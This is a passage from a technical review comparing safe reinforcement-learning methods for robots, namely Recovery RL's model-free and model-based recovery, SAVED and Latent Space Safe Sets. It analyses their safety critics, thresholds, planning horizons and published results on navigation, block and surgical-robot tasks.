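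The image version of Recovery RL lacks even this protection. Its forward network outputs a single latent state with no variance, and there are no other networks to compare that prediction with. The encoder's variance describes only uncertainty about the current image, not about what an action will do.

Image-based planners can also use ensembles. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, plan from 64 × 64 images with a VAE and a probabilistic model similar to PETS. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), which predates Recovery RL, presented a recurrent latent model with both random and deterministic components. A recurrent model carries information forward from earlier steps, whereas the standard model in the experiments of Nair and colleagues starts from a single image and so has no information about velocity.

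### Looking ahead before switching

The method described so far uses the model only to choose the recovery action. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest also using it to decide when recovery should start. This would involve predicting one or k steps ahead and checking whether the future states and actions stay in the safe region, where Q_risk is at most ε_risk. They did not test this variant, and Thananjeyan's thesis still presents it only as a possibility.

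They leave the details open, but one way to do it would be:

1. Let the task policy propose an action, and predict the state that follows.
2. Ask the task policy what it would do in the predicted state, and score that action with the critic.
3. Repeat for k steps, and switch to recovery if any score exceeds ε_risk.

For images, the task policy would need a decoded image at each step, unless it had learned to act on latent states.

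The benefit would be an earlier warning. With the Image Maze settings, the ordinary switch reacts five steps before a collision that is certain to happen. If the model correctly predicts three steps ahead, the switch could react eight steps before the collision, because the third predicted state is five steps away from it.

A single critic score that is too high would trigger recovery in the lookahead, whereas in the planner's sum the other scores dilute the error. If each check of a safe state has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, checking the present state and five predicted states raises the chance of at least one to about 11%. A single score that is too low would do less harm in the lookahead, because the score at another step may still reveal the danger.

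Errors in the model could also cause false alarms or make the lookahead miss a coming collision. But if the designer keeps the ordinary check on the current image, a wrong prediction can't cancel that check's warnings. The lookahead is therefore a safer use of a doubtful model than the planner, where a wrong prediction can determine the robot's next movement. The closest test is the comparison by Li and colleagues described earlier, in which prediction did better than Recovery RL's critic.

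## What happened when both kinds were trained on the same data

Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a model-free and a model-based version of Recovery RL with the same task-policy algorithm and offline data, and ran both in six simulated tasks. Both did well in the four navigation tasks, including the one that used images. The model-based version was clearly better in the two block tasks, but the robot in those tasks apparently worked from measurements rather than camera images.

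### The tasks and the score

In Navigation 1, Navigation 2 and Maze, the agent is a point that moves around a flat space and observes its own position. Image Maze is a shorter maze in which the agent gets only images. In the block task, Object Extraction, a gripper has to lift a red block without toppling any block. A harder version adds another arm that swings in and out of the workspace, and touching that arm is also a violation. Every violation ends the attempt.

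The score is a ratio, counted from the start of practice:

(task successes + 1) / (constraint violations + 1)

A robot with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, while one with 39 successes and a single violation scores 20 despite completing the task less than half as often. A high ratio can therefore come from caution as well as from skill. The ratio also swings widely when violations are rare, since going from none to one cuts it in half. Thananjeyan and colleagues averaged ten runs per method, which reduces these swings, and also plotted successes and violations separately.

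| Task | Input | Offline transitions | With violations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Position | 8,000 | 455 (5.7%) | Both versions beat earlier methods |
| Navigation 2 | Position | 8,000 | 778 (9.7%) | Both beat earlier methods |
| Maze | Position | 10,000 | 1,163 (11.6%) | Both beat earlier methods |
| Image Maze | Images | 20,000 | 3,466 (17.3%) | Both beat earlier methods |
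| Block task | Measurements (inferred) | 20,000 | 363 (1.8%) | Model-based clearly better |
| Block task with moving arm | Measurements (inferred) | 20,000 | 896 (4.5%) | Model-based clearly better |
| Surgical robot | Images | 6,000 | 649 (10.8%) | Model-free beat two other methods; no model-based run |

The five "earlier methods" each train a single policy to both pursue the goal and avoid violations. The paper's headline figure, a ratio 2 to 80 times higher than the next best method's, comes from a comparison with these methods, not between the planner and the actor. The paper shows the gap between planner and actor only as curves, without giving a number. In the block task, the model-based version had the most successes and the fewest violations of any method. With the moving arm, it completed the task less often than the best competitor, but more safely.

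An earlier version of the paper, with three runs per method instead of ten, reported the same pattern across the tasks, so the planner's advantage with blocks is unlikely to be due to a few lucky runs.

### Why the planner did better with blocks

The offline data somewhat support the hypothesis that the planner is less affected by errors in the safety critic. Violations made up the smallest share of the data in the two block tasks, so the critic had relatively few unsafe examples to learn from.

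But the scarcity of violating transitions can't fully explain the actor's poor results, because the task with the moving arm had 896 of them, more than Navigation 1 or Navigation 2, and the actor still did poorly. Contact probably matters too. Near a wall, moving away is nearly always right, whereas the right movement near a stack depends on how the gripper is touching it. One could test the hypothesis directly by adding known errors to the critic and checking whether the actor's performance drops more than the planner's, but the paper doesn't include this experiment.

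There is also a difference in settings that makes the comparison less clean than it looks. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the discount factor and the threshold separately for the two versions, which affects how much warning the switch gives before an inevitable violation:

| Task | Model-free: discount, threshold | Warning | Model-based: discount, threshold | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Maze | 0.65, 0.10 | 5 steps | 0.60, 0.05 | 5 steps |
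| Block task | 0.75, 0.25 | 4 steps | 0.85, 0.35 | 6 steps |
| Block task with moving arm | 0.85, 0.35 | 6 steps | 0.85, 0.25 | 8 steps |

The paper prints the model-free threshold for Image Maze as "0, 1", presumably meaning 0.1, the value the competing methods used. In the three tasks with known positions, the two versions had identical settings. So in both tasks where the planner did better, it also had two more steps to act, assuming an accurate critic.

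The different settings don't make the comparison unfair, since each version got the ones that suited it, and the actor may have done no better with an earlier warning. But the published sensitivity tests for the block task cover only the model-based version, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from planning and how much from the earlier switch.

The two versions also share the same data only at the start. Once practice begins, each learns from its own attempts, and a robot that topples fewer blocks collects different experience. The ablations on the block task suggest that this difference matters less than the shared initial data. Recovery RL did much worse without offline training of the critic and the recovery policy. Performance fell much less when Thananjeyan and colleagues kept the offline training but stopped updating the critic and the recovery policy during practice.

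### How little data the planner needed

In the block task, the model-based version still performed well with 1,000 offline transitions instead of 20,000, and its performance dropped significantly only with fewer than 1,000. At the full dataset's violation rate, 1,000 transitions would contain about 18 violations.

This would be very useful for a physical robot, because someone has to stage those accidents. But there is no matching test of the model-free version, so the result doesn't show that planning needs less data than an actor. It also doesn't show that 1,000 transitions would be enough with a camera, because an image-based planner has to learn an encoder as well as how things move, while one that starts from measurements only has to learn how things move.

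The planner was also fairly easy to tune. For a given discount factor, it kept violations low over a range of thresholds. Methods that combine reward and safety in one objective were more sensitive to the penalty weight, and trying a bad penalty weight on a real robot means toppling some blocks.

### Did the block task use images?

The block tasks probably used low-dimensional measurements, and therefore the PETS planner, although Thananjeyan and colleagues never state outright what the robot observes in them. They describe Image Maze as their test of control from vision and the block tasks as their test of contact. Their task descriptions mention image inputs only for Image Maze and the robot experiments, and the abstract lists "two contact-rich manipulation tasks and an image-based navigation task". One caption could suggest otherwise, because it describes learning contact-rich tasks from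 images "in simulation experiments and on a physical robotic system".

Sorting the experiments by input and type of task shows what is missing:

| | Measurements | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Both versions, both good | Both versions, both good |
| Manipulation | Both versions, planner clearly better | No comparison |

The surgical robot experiments do not fill the empty cell, mainly because Thananjeyan and colleagues ran only model-free recovery on the robot. The project page also calls the obstacle task contact-rich manipulation, but the robot only had to move its tip past fixed obstacles, with nothing to grasp or topple. Recovery RL's ratio on that task was about three times that of its better competitor. In another task on the same robot, where the tip had to stay out of an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace, it was 12 times as high. These results show that an actor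 trained on a safety critic can work from real camera images, but they don't show how a planner would have done.

Recovery RL does not directly compare the two kinds of recovery on manipulation from images. The planner's successes with blocks and in Image Maze can't be combined to fill this gap, because it used PETS with blocks and the latent model in the maze. A camera-based block task would require the latent model, the weaker of the two, to predict the harder kind of motion. LS3 and the block-plucking experiments of Seo and colleagues, discussed in later sections, provide more relevant evidence.

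### Which policy was in control when violations happened

The table gives the average share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was active, with its standard error, for both versions:

| Task | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.828 ± 0.115 | 0.858 ± 0.039 |
| Image Maze | 0.717 ± 0.156 | 0.583 ± 0.059 |
| Block task | 0.954 ± 0.024 | 0.983 ± 0.017 |
| Block task with moving arm | 0.550 ± 0.049 | 0.269 ± 0.055 |
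| Surgical robot | 0.000 ± 0.000 | Not run |

A high share points to recovery that failed or started too late, and a low one to a critic that missed the danger.

On the surgical robot, using a planner triggered by the same critic would have made no difference. More examples of collisions, a lower threshold, or a lookahead with a model might have helped.

On the block task, by contrast, the critic detected almost every violation with either version. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because, where a recovery policy is hard to learn, the same signal could be used to call a human supervisor. That seems realistic if the robot can stop and wait, but less so once a block has begun to tip, because a warning of four to six steps gives a person very little time to respond.

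In Image Maze, both versions had a mixture of the two problems. The difference between 0.717 and 0.583 is 0.134, which is smaller than its standard error of about 0.17 (treating the two sets of runs as independent). It could easily be noise, so it isn't good evidence that the planner recovered better and left mostly the collisions the critic had missed.

With the moving arm, the difference is 0.281 with a standard error of about 0.07, so it is much harder to attribute to chance. As a hypothetical example, suppose the critic misses nine collisions with either version. If the actor also fails to prevent 11 collisions that the critic detected, the share of collisions that were detected but not prevented is 11/20, or 0.55. If the planner fails to prevent only three, the share is 3/12, or 0.25. These invented counts roughly reproduce the published shares and fit the planner's better results in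 this task. If this is what happened, further improvement would have to come mainly from the critic.

The shares can't rank the two versions, though. In the block task they are almost the same, but the model-based version had the fewest violations of all the methods.

### A broader comparison, without recovery

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared learning a policy with planning through latent states in far more detail, though not for recovery. They built 23 datasets of varying size and quality and trained six methods on them. None of the data contained rewards, and the methods had no further training through interaction with the environment.

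Most of the experiments took place in Two-Rooms, where a dot must pass through a door to reach a goal in the other room within 200 steps. The agent sees 64 × 64 images. Five of the six methods are model-free. Four learn a policy that takes the current state and a goal as input, and the fifth, HILP, learns a latent space in which the distance between two states matches the number of steps between them. The sixth, PLDM, learns an encoder and a latent dynamics model, then plans a path whose predicted latent states are close to the goal's.

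The table shows the success rates with three million transitions, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Good data | No recorded path through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM (planner) | 79.6% | 34.4% |

The planner's figure for good data is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives 97.4%, but HILP did better whichever figure is correct. When the data contained no path through the door, the planner came second, far behind HILP and not clearly ahead of HIQL, whose result varied by about 14 percentage points between runs. A model-free method with a well-organised latent space can therefore handle gaps in the data better than a planner.

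The planner learned well from small datasets. With a few thousand transitions, it succeeded almost half the time. With 20,312 transitions, about as many as Recovery RL had for Image Maze and the block task, it significantly outperformed all five model-free methods over ten runs each. HILP reached a perfect success rate, but only with much more data.

Random movements were also good enough to train the planner, which only has to learn what each movement does. HILP worked with them too, and its results did not differ significantly from the planner's. The other four methods did much worse. This matters for recovery, where the data often come from clumsy, deliberately unsafe behaviour that no policy should imitate.

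### How much of this carries over to recovery

Some of the planner's advantage comes from a problem that recovery policies don't have. Sobal and colleagues think the four goal-directed policies failed on poor data because they had trained mostly on goals close to the starting point, so distant goals were unfamiliar. Recovery has no distant goal, since an actor trained on a safety critic only has to choose a movement that lowers the predicted risk.

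The results in new surroundings are more relevant, but they may not carry over to Recovery RL. Sobal and colleagues trained six methods on random movements in as few as five small mazes, then tested them in mazes with other layouts. Only the planner still worked well, although all six succeeded at least 97% of the time when trained and tested in a single maze. HILP failed because its learned distances were no longer meaningful in unfamiliar mazes. The planner in Recovery RL also relies on a learned score, so even if its model correctly predicts how a new arrangement of blocks will move, its critic may misjudge the result.

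The study's closest test to recovery was a chase. Sobal and colleagues reversed the planner's objective, without further training, so that it maximised the distance to a pursuer instead of minimising the distance to a goal. The planner escaped more often than HILP. They left out the other four methods, which can't be set to avoid a state. This shows that a model trained for no particular purpose can be used to avoid danger. However, the agent received the pursuer's state at every step, so it never had to learn from labelled examples what was dangerous.

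Image models that learn by reconstructing pictures, as Recovery RL's does, may work poorly for planning. When Sobal and colleagues trained the encoder and dynamics model with reconstruction instead, success in Two-Rooms fell from 97.4% to 26.2%. An adapted version of DreamerV3, a well-known world model that also reconstructs images, reached 24.0%. But these planners measured distances between latent states, and reconstruction doesn't guarantee that those distances are meaningful. A planner that minimises a critic's risk scores doesn't rely on them. This may be why Recovery RL's planner could do well in Image Maze with a reconstruction-based model.

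A planner can also fail with a good model if it scores its plans badly. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied planners that look many steps ahead but execute only the first few before planning again. If such a planner scores only the final predicted state, it scores each plan on a state that the robot will never reach with that plan. Scoring the last state the robot would reach before replanning fixed the poor results in a two-room task and in PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block. Recovery RL avoids this problem because it adds up the risk at every step, including those it executes. In other comparisons, though, a planner's failure doesn't prove that its model was poor.

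The biggest obstacle to applying the 2025 results is that mistakes in Two-Rooms do almost no lasting harm. If the dot runs into a wall, it stops there and can try again, with up to 200 steps to reach the goal, whereas a toppled stack stays toppled. The study also left out manipulation and partially observable tasks. Sobal and colleagues list both omissions as limitations and call for more exhaustive tests. The study's environments are also all deterministic.

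Planning at every step took 16 seconds per 200-step episode, compared with 3.6 seconds for GCIQL, a model-free policy. Planning only every fourth step cut the planner's time to 4.8 seconds and kept 95% of its success rate. That trade-off works well for moving a dot to a door. But in Image Maze, where the switch gives five steps of warning, a recovery planner on the same schedule would take four of those steps before using a new image to correct its plan.

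## Planning that must be able to return to a learned safe set

The planner in Recovery RL runs only after the safety critic has rejected an action, but a model can also help before there is any danger. A single planner can handle the whole task if it accepts only plans that end in a state from which the robot has completed the task before. Because every plan returns to such a state, this approach has no separate recovery policy to switch to.

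### Past successes as a safe set

The idea comes from learning model predictive control (MPC), which suits systems that repeat one task from one starting point, such as a car driving laps of a track. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) assumes that the controller has an exact model of the system. After each successful attempt, the controller adds every state the system visited to the safe set. The system reached the goal from each of these states without violating a constraint, so it can do so again by repeating the recorded actions.

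The controller plans N steps ahead, and the last state of every plan must be in the safe set. It adds to each plan's cost the lowest cost of getting from that last state to the goal in any earlier attempt. Without this added cost, the controller could keep ending its plans in safe states that are no closer to the goal.

Suppose a gripper once moved through states A, B, C, D and E and then reached the goal G. On the next attempt, the controller plans three steps ahead and finds a shortcut, A → X → Y → E. X and Y are new, but the plan ends at E, so the controller accepts it and moves to X, where it plans again. It may find a better plan, but X → Y → E → G is already valid because it joins the rest of the old plan to the recorded move from E to G. The same holds at every later step, so the controller always has a valid plan, a property control theorists call recursive feasibility. If the attempt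 succeeds, X and Y join the safe set, and the next attempt can explore from there.

The proof requires the gripper to arrive exactly where the model predicted. With a learned model, it might end up slightly to one side of X. The remaining moves would then take it slightly to one side of E, to a place almost certainly not on the list of stored states.

One remedy is to count everything between the stored states as safe too. *Adaptive MPC for Iterative Tasks* (2018) justifies this for linear systems with convex constraints, where any weighted average of two successful paths is also a successful path. This no longer works when there is an obstacle, because the average of a path that passes it on the left and one that passes it on the right can go through it.

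Uncertainty about the system's motion is harder to handle. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) points out that the usual argument about reusing the old plan no longer applies, and constructs a safe set that allows for disturbances. Thananjeyan's thesis extends the guarantees to nonlinear systems by including in the safe set the states the robot visited and every state that a disturbance could have led to. But the controller still has to know the dynamics and the distribution of the disturbances.

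A small safe set also makes a controller cautious, because it must reject any plan that can't return the system to the set in time. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) describes this problem for a filter that adjusts the actions another controller proposes. The filter starts with a conservative set and enlarges it with the solutions to its earlier planning problems, so that it changes fewer of the proposed actions.

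### SAVED: learning the model as well

*Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations* (SAVED; Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) drops the known model and the guarantees that depended on it. SAVED learns the dynamics with an ensemble of five networks, as PETS does, and searches for plans with the cross-entropy method. It starts from demonstrations that must succeed but can be slow.

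SAVED fills the gaps between stored states using a kernel density estimate with a top-hat kernel, so a state counts as safe if it lies within a distance α of any stored state. The planner simulates each action sequence several times and discards it if any run ends outside the safe set or if too many runs violate a constraint.

On a simulated navigation task, a robot could barely explore and sometimes failed to make progress when α was too small, and it wandered into unsafe areas early in training when α was too large.

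In the most demanding test, tying a surgical knot, one arm of a da Vinci surgical robot had to wrap a thread around the other arm while staying within 1 cm of the demonstrated paths. SAVED had 100 demonstrations of about 34 steps each. During its first 50 attempts it succeeded more than 75% of the time, while the two competing methods succeeded less than 5% of the time. Soft actor-critic almost always left the permitted area. PETS without a safe set or a value function rarely left it, but almost never finished. After about an hour of practice, SAVED tied the knot in all 20 trials, in 21.9 steps on average.

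That is a strong result for an hour on a physical robot, but the learning problem was small. SAVED controlled only the wrapping movement, a fixed program did the rest, and the model covered only the grippers' three-dimensional positions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the safe set, because the PETS planner lacked the value function too. Better evidence comes from the simulated navigation tasks, where removing only the safe set sharply reduced the success rate, especially with obstacles.

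In another task on the same robot, the arm had to trace a figure eight, which crosses itself in the middle. SAVED found a shortcut to the goal at the crossing, because a stored position does not record how much of the figure the arm has already traced. The researchers had to split the figure into two parts and train on each separately.

SAVED's distance test is poorly suited to camera images because the distance between two images doesn't reliably show what has changed in the scene. SAVED's states had fewer than 17 numbers, while a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288. Suppose each colour value lies between 0 and 1. If the lighting brightens every value by 0.05, the new image is 5.5 from the old one. If a block starts to tip and changes every colour value in 20 pixels by 0.5, the distance is only 3.9. With an α large enough to count the brighter image as safe, the test would also count the tipping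 block as safe.

### LS3: a classifier instead of a list

*Latent Space Safe Sets (LS3)* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to images. It learns the safe set in a latent space, so the planner can check whether a predicted latent state belongs to it. A neural network trained to distinguish states in successful attempts from other states performs this check. The check takes the same time however many successes the robot has had, whereas a direct search through stored states takes longer as more states are stored.

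Five learned models work with LS3's latent state of 32 numbers:

- a dynamics ensemble, which predicts a distribution over the next latent state;
- a constraint classifier f_C, which estimates the probability that a state violates a constraint;
- a goal classifier f_G, which estimates whether the task is complete;
- a value function V, which estimates the reward still to come;
- the safe-set classifier f_S.

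The goal and the constraint need classifiers because a predicted latent state may not correspond to any real image. In LS3's cable task, a simple colour test on the camera image shows whether the cable touches an obstacle, but that test does not work on a latent state, which is a vector of 32 numbers.

The value function compensates for the planner's short horizon. The robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, and the discount factor is 0.99, so a state 10 steps from the goal has a value of about −9.6 and one 100 steps away has a value of about −63. A three-step plan can't reach the goal from either state, but the planner can use these values to determine which is closer.

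### Training the safe-set classifier

The obvious labels for the classifier, 1 for every state in a successful attempt and 0 for all others, undervalue good states in failed attempts. If a robot pushes two blocks correctly and then knocks the third off the table, every image from the attempt gets a 0, even though the early ones look just like images from successful attempts.

*LS3* therefore trains f_S towards this target:

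max(1 if s_t is in a successful attempt, γ_S · f_S(s_{t+1}))

In a successful attempt, every target is still 1. In a failed attempt, a state gets partial credit if the robot went from there to a state that the classifier rates as safe. The factor γ_S reduces the credit at each step.

As an example, take four consecutive states from a failed attempt. The gripper starts on an unfamiliar side of a block (s₁), moves around it (s₂ and s₃) and arrives at a position that it passed through in many successful attempts (s₄). Only later does it knock the block off the table. Because of the successful attempts, the classifier rates s₄ at 0.95. Once its scores have settled, the earlier states have these targets:

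| State | Simple label | Target with γ_S = 0.9 | Target with γ_S = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₃ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86 | 0.29 |
| s₂ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.77 | 0.09 |
| s₁ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.77 = 0.69 | 0.03 |

If γ_S is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, the safe set includes s₃ and narrowly excludes s₂. If γ_S is 0.3, all three states fall well below the threshold.

This classifier spreads safety backwards through the data, whereas the safety critic in Recovery RL spreads danger. One good next state is enough to raise a target, which can make the classifier too optimistic. If the robot leaves similar states many times, training corrects for this by averaging over the different outcomes. For example, if half the departures from s₃ lead to s₄ and the other half topple the block at once, the targets of 0.86 and 0 average out at 0.43, well below the threshold. Averaging can't correct the target for a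 state that the robot has left only once, with a lucky outcome.

In the hardest simulated task, in which a robot arm pushes three blocks, LS3 performed significantly worse with the simple labels than with the recursion. It also learned more slowly with the simple labels in an arm-reaching task, but the two versions were about equal in a navigation task. The pushing task used a γ_S of 0.9 and the other two used 0.3, so it is unsurprising that pushing benefited most from the recursion.

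### The planning problem

At every step, LS3 encodes the current image and looks for the actions a_t to a_{t+H−1} that maximise:

E[ f_G(ẑ_{t+1}) + … + f_G(ẑ_{t+H−1}) + V(ẑ_{t+H}) ]

Each ẑ is a predicted latent state. The plan also has to satisfy two chance constraints, which are limits on estimated probabilities:

- P( f_S(ẑ_{t+H}) ≥ δ_S ) ≥ 1 − η, so the plan probably ends in the safe set;
- P( ẑ_{t+i} violates a constraint ) ≤ δ_C for every i from 0 to H − 1, so the states before the end probably violate nothing.

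The safe-set threshold δ_S starts at 0.8 in most tasks. *LS3* also uses the symbol δ_S for η, which can't be right if taken literally. With both at 0.8, a plan would need only a 20% probability of ending in the safe set, and lowering δ_S would loosen one part of the condition while tightening the other.

The limit on violations, δ_C, is a fairly loose 0.2 in every task. LS3 simulates each action sequence 20 times, so roughly four of the simulated futures may violate a constraint at a given step. In the pushing task, the robot generally violated the constraint less often when the limit was lower.

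The search takes a lot of computation. In the pushing task, LS3 draws 1,000 action sequences in each of five rounds and simulates each sequence 20 times for three steps, a total of 300,000 predictions per robot action. Slow planning was already a limitation of SAVED. Thananjeyan's thesis proposes training a fast policy to imitate the planner, and reports up to 20 times less computation time per action on a surgical robot, though that test used a PETS planner rather than LS3.

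### When no plan qualifies

In learning MPC with an exact model, the rest of the previous plan is always available. LS3 can't guarantee this, because the last prediction may have been wrong or the random search may have missed the few plans that would qualify.

If no plan in a round of the search meets the safe-set condition, LS3 multiplies the threshold δ_S by 0.8 and restarts the search. A threshold of 0.8 falls to 0.64, then to 0.51 and 0.41, with no lower limit. Suppose a block is tipping and every plan ends in a state that the classifier rates at 0.1. After ten reductions the threshold is 0.086, so all those plans qualify. LS3 then picks the one with the highest expected reward, and the robot carries on with its task.

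When LS3 can't find a plan that returns the robot to a familiar state, it accepts a weaker definition of safety. This keeps the robot moving, which is useful when the classifier is too strict about an unfamiliar but harmless scene. But failing to find a way back is also a warning, and it would be a good time to stop, call a person or hand over to a recovery policy. LS3 instead continues, and its definition of safety gets weaker as the situation gets less familiar.

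The limit on constraint violations stays at 0.2. LS3 enforces both conditions by giving plans that break them a large negative reward, so if every plan breaks the limit, the robot still executes one of them.

In tests with different starting values of the threshold δ_S, the robot could complete the pushing task after offline training alone only if δ_S was high enough. Very high values also did badly, because the planner found isolated states that the classifier had rated too highly. Planners exploit errors in a dynamics model in the same way, but here the error is in the definition of safety.

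### How LS3 compared with Recovery RL

LS3 was tested on three simulated tasks with camera images. In the navigation task, a point has to get around an obstacle. In the reacher task, an arm with two joints has to reach a target without entering a forbidden zone. In the pushing task, a robot has to push three blocks forward, one after another, without pushing any off the table.

LS3's main competitor was soft actor-critic with Recovery RL. The table shows the share of training attempts that succeeded, followed by the share that violated a constraint, averaged over ten runs:

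| Task | LS3 | LS3 without safe set | Soft actor-critic with Recovery RL | Soft actor-critic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.988 / 0.005 | 0.818 / 0.019 | 0.184 / 0.001 | 0.363 / 0.006 |
| Reacher | 0.870 / 0.102 | 0.736 / 0.247 | 0.473 / 0.142 | 0.502 / 0.146 |
| Pushing | 0.648 / 0.107 | 0.366 / 0.122 | 0.466 / 0.054 | 0.425 / 0.033 |

LS3 had a higher average success rate than the other methods tested in all three tasks. These averages cover all of training, so they largely measure how quickly each method learned. According to Wilcox and colleagues, soft actor-critic, both with and without Recovery RL, eventually matched LS3's performance.

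The safety results are less favourable to LS3. In the pushing task, it violated the constraint about twice as often as soft actor-critic with Recovery RL, and the difference of 0.053 is about three times its standard error if the runs are treated as independent. LS3 had the lower violation rate only in the reacher task, where the difference of 0.040 is no larger than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

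Removing the safe set lowered the success rate in every task, most of all in block pushing. It also more than doubled the violation rate in the reacher task and almost quadrupled it in navigation. In block pushing, the violation rate rose only from 0.107 to 0.122, well within the noise, so the safe set seems to have helped the robot finish that task much more than it prevented violations.

*LS3* also includes an experiment on a da Vinci surgical robot, which held one end of a cable and had to guide it to a target without letting the cable or the gripper touch an obstacle. This requires predicting how the rest of the cable will bend. Over three runs, LS3 learned to complete the task in less time than its demonstrations took. It also had fewer violations than soft actor-critic with or without Recovery RL, neither of which learned the task. *LS3* shows the success and violation rates only as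 a bar chart.

The LS3 cable experiment is the most relevant physical test so far because the robot had to manipulate a flexible object from visual input. But all the methods received images in which the cable had already been separated from the background, which removed part of the difficulty of working with a camera. LS3 also had 420 successful demonstrations to learn from.

### What the comparison measures

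These experiments do not compare model-based with model-free recovery. LS3 plans the whole task with a model, while the competitor learns the task without one and adds a recovery policy. *LS3* does not specify whether that recovery policy was an actor or a planner. It mentions the published Recovery RL code and lists only two extra settings, the critic's discount factor and the threshold. A planner would also need a horizon and search settings, so an actor seems more likely, but this is a guess.

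The two settings raise a bigger problem. In the reacher and cable tasks, the discount factor was 0.55 and the threshold 0.7. By the safety critic's equation, an action that is certain to cause a violation at the next step scores 0.55, so an accurate critic would never trigger recovery before the violation. (If the software assigns the violation to the action that causes it, that action scores 1, and recovery starts at the last possible step.) The other tasks had these settings:

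| Task | Discount factor | Threshold | Warning with an accurate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.95 | 0.8 | 4 steps |
| Reacher | 0.55 | 0.7 | None |
| Pushing | 0.75 | 0.7 | 1 step |
| Cable routing | 0.55 | 0.7 | None |

Each warning is one step longer under the alternative reading. In Recovery RL's own image and block experiments, the warning was four to eight steps long.

The researchers tried three or four combinations for each simulated task and reported the best. If they judged performance mainly by reward, this procedure would favour settings that rarely interrupt the task policy. The results are consistent with that. In the reacher task, adding Recovery RL lowered the violation rate only from 0.146 to 0.142. In navigation, where the warning was longer, the rate fell from 0.006 to 0.001, but the success rate halved. A learned critic can score actions too high, so recovery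 may have started more often than the table suggests. Even so, LS3 was probably compared with a recovery policy that was hardly ever active in two of the three simulated tasks.

The methods also used the data differently. For pushing, the researchers collected 500 successful demonstrations and 300 attempts with random movements or violations. LS3 learned its safe set, value function and goal classifier from the successful demonstrations. Soft actor-critic used those demonstrations to imitate the actions and initialise its reward critic, while its safety critic trained on all the offline data. Using all the data for the reward critic too made the results worse.

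The choice between the two methods depends partly on what data are available. Unlike Recovery RL's safety critic and recovery policy, LS3 can't start without successful demonstrations, though these can be slow and clumsy.

In *LS3*, Wilcox and colleagues suggest that some competing methods had fewer violations because they completed the task much less often. A policy that rarely makes progress spends less time near the hazard, so it has fewer chances to commit a violation.

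One way to test this explanation is to count violations per 100 successes:

| Task | LS3 | Soft actor-critic with Recovery RL | Soft actor-critic alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Reacher | 12 | 30 | 29 |
| Pushing | 17 | 12 | 8 |

The explanation works well for navigation, where the difference between LS3 and Recovery RL disappears, but it accounts for only part of the difference in pushing. If violations had risen in proportion to successes, LS3's violation rate in pushing would have been about 0.075 instead of 0.107.

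Successes are an imperfect measure of exposure to violations, since a robot can also come close to pushing a block off the table in an attempt that runs out of time. But the competitors had more attempts that ended with neither a success nor a violation, so counting those attempts would make LS3 look worse. LS3 had more violations per success than its competitors in the simulated task that most resembles real manipulation, perhaps because it pushed the blocks faster or closer to the edge.

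### Past successes and recoverable states

A state can be safe even if the robot has never succeeded from it. Rosolia and Borrelli describe their stored states as a sample of the set of all states from which some sequence of actions leads to the goal. Some states outside that set are safe too, because a robot that can no longer finish its task may still be able to stop without an accident.

In the block task from earlier in the report, suppose the gripper has pulled the middle block halfway out and the stack begins to lean. Letting go and backing away might save the stack, even if the robot could no longer remove the block in that attempt. A recovery policy should search for this movement. But no successful demonstration passes through such a state, so LS3 would rate the state as unsafe.

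Thananjeyan's thesis draws the same distinction. It calls the set of past successes conservative and the safe set in Recovery RL much larger, because the latter depends only on the predicted probability of a violation. Nakamura and colleagues also start from failures, computing which latent states make failure unavoidable and treating the rest as safe. Their method needs no demonstrations of recovery.

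Building the safe set from past successes helps when data are scarce. An unfamiliar state is outside the set by default, whereas a safety critic may give it a low risk score because its training data contain no failures there. LS3 loses some of this advantage by using a neural network, which can also rate an unfamiliar state too highly, and loses more by lowering the threshold.

The safe set is limited to one task. If the robot has to lift a different block, its past successes may be of little use, even though the stack can topple in much the same ways. The set also depends on each attempt starting from a similar arrangement, so if somebody moves a block a few centimetres beforehand, a safe scene may not resemble any past success.

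### How far ahead to plan

The horizon H determines how far a plan can stray from past successes. If H is 1, the next state must be in the safe set. If H is 10, the plan can pass through nine unfamiliar states before it returns.

In the pushing task, LS3 learned quickly and explored steadily with a planning horizon of H = 1, but soon stopped improving because it couldn't try anything substantially new. H = 3 gave the best balance. With longer horizons, the robot could no longer complete the task reliably. *LS3* attributes this to modelling errors, and also notes that a long horizon lets the robot explore too far from the safe set. These explanations are compatible because plans that stray further from the safe set also visit more states unlike the training data, where the model is least reliable.

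A three-step planning horizon is very short for a task that lasts up to 150 steps. SAVED planned 10 steps ahead when it tied knots, and Recovery RL planned 15 steps ahead in the block tasks. These numbers aren't strictly comparable because steps differ in length between tasks. But SAVED planned from measured positions, and Recovery RL probably did too in the block tasks, so the difference is at least consistent with image-based models being less accurate when objects touch.

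With such a short horizon, the constraint classifier can give little early warning. In the run that Nakamura and colleagues recorded, the blocks' fall became unavoidable at step 14 and was visible at step 28. With H = 3, LS3's constraint classifier would have examined predictions only two steps ahead, so it could not have detected the fall before step 26. Any earlier warning would have had to come from the safe-set classifier, whose threshold LS3 lowers whenever no plan qualifies.

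## Recovery policies trained inside a world model

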